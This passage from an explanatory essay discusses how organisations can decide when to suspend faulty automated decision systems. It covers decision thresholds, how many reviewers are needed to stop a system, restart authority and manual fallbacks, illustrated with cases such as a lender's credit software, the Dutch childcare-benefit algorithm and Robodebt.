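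Suppose the cost of suspending a system is the same whether or not the fault is real. Suspension is then worthwhile when:

chance that the fault is real > cost of a day's suspension ÷ harm that a day's suspension would prevent if the fault is real

The lender's reviewers correct 40 of the 100 wrong refusals each day, so a suspension would prevent the other 60. If one wrong refusal is as bad as making 50 people wait a day, preventing those 60 is worth 3,000 one-day delays. Suspending the whole system would delay 2,000 applicants, so the lender should be at least 67% sure of the fault before doing so. If only 200 applicants a day are paid weekly, the lender could hold just their cases and would need to be only 7% sure. It can therefore start a partial suspension on much weaker evidence if it knows which cases are affected.

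An organisation can sometimes remove the harm without suspending the system. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. In May 2025, the national audit office warned that fraud investigators could read the advisers' notes. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency still uses the algorithm. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the algorithm had identified most of them. Suspending it could deprive other parents of help, whereas blocking the investigators' access to the notes would address that problem directly.

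### How many people should be able to stop a system?

Reviewers are often the first to see that something is wrong, and a fault may appear when the only manager with the power to stop the system is away. Managers may also have reasons to wait. U.S. Bank ended the tests that showed it was missing suspicious transactions, and senior Robodebt staff resisted an overhaul because of budget targets.

The case for limiting the power to suspend a system is that a single reviewer sees only a small part of the system's work and may mistake a run of odd cases for a fault. A reviewer with a long queue might also stop the system to get a break from the work, and one who dislikes a lawful policy could suspend it to block that policy. The people harmed by a suspension, such as claimants waiting for money, have no say in the decision.

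Requiring two reviewers to agree can reduce needless stops a great deal. Suppose that, on a day when the fault is present, each of the lender's 40 reviewers has a 5% chance of recognising it and calling for a stop. On an ordinary day, each has a 0.1% chance of calling for one by mistake. If they decide independently:

| | Any one reviewer can stop the system | Two must call for a stop on the same day |
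|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a real fault on a given day | 87% | 60% |
| Needless stops | About 10 a year | About one every five years |

With two reviewers, the chance of stopping the fault within three days is still 94%. That trade is reasonable for credit decisions, where a few days' delay is usually tolerable, but not for an oil platform, where people could die in that time. The calculation assumes that reviewers don't influence one another. If one tells a colleague about a suspected fault, the colleague's call adds less evidence.

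The lender could therefore let any two reviewers, or an automatic alarm, pause the affected group of cases for one day. Someone outside the lending team would then decide whether to extend the pause or suspend the whole system. Reviewers who call a pause would need the same protection from retaliation as those who override single cases.

### Restarting, and working without the system

Fewer people should be able to restart a system than to stop it, because a mistaken restart brings the fault back. The offshore rule allows only one person to restart but doesn't require that person to be independent of production. For automated decisions, someone without a sales or savings target would be a better choice. That person could ask for a written explanation of the fault, a new test on the cases the system got wrong, and a plan for correcting past decisions.

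While the system is off, people have to decide its cases. If a case takes 20 minutes without the software instead of 6 with it, the staffing formula gives about 106 extra reviewers for a full suspension, or about 11 if the lender suspends only decisions on people paid weekly. Few lenders have 106 trained people to spare, so a manager may keep a faulty system running because there aren't enough people to do the work without it.

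A fallback is much easier to provide if people never stopped doing the task. Dutch probation officers already formed their own judgement of each person, so they could continue to advise judges without OxRec. England could replace the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments because schools had already submitted them. A lender would have at least part of a fallback ready if its reviewers decided some cases without the software every week, which would also help them keep their skill.
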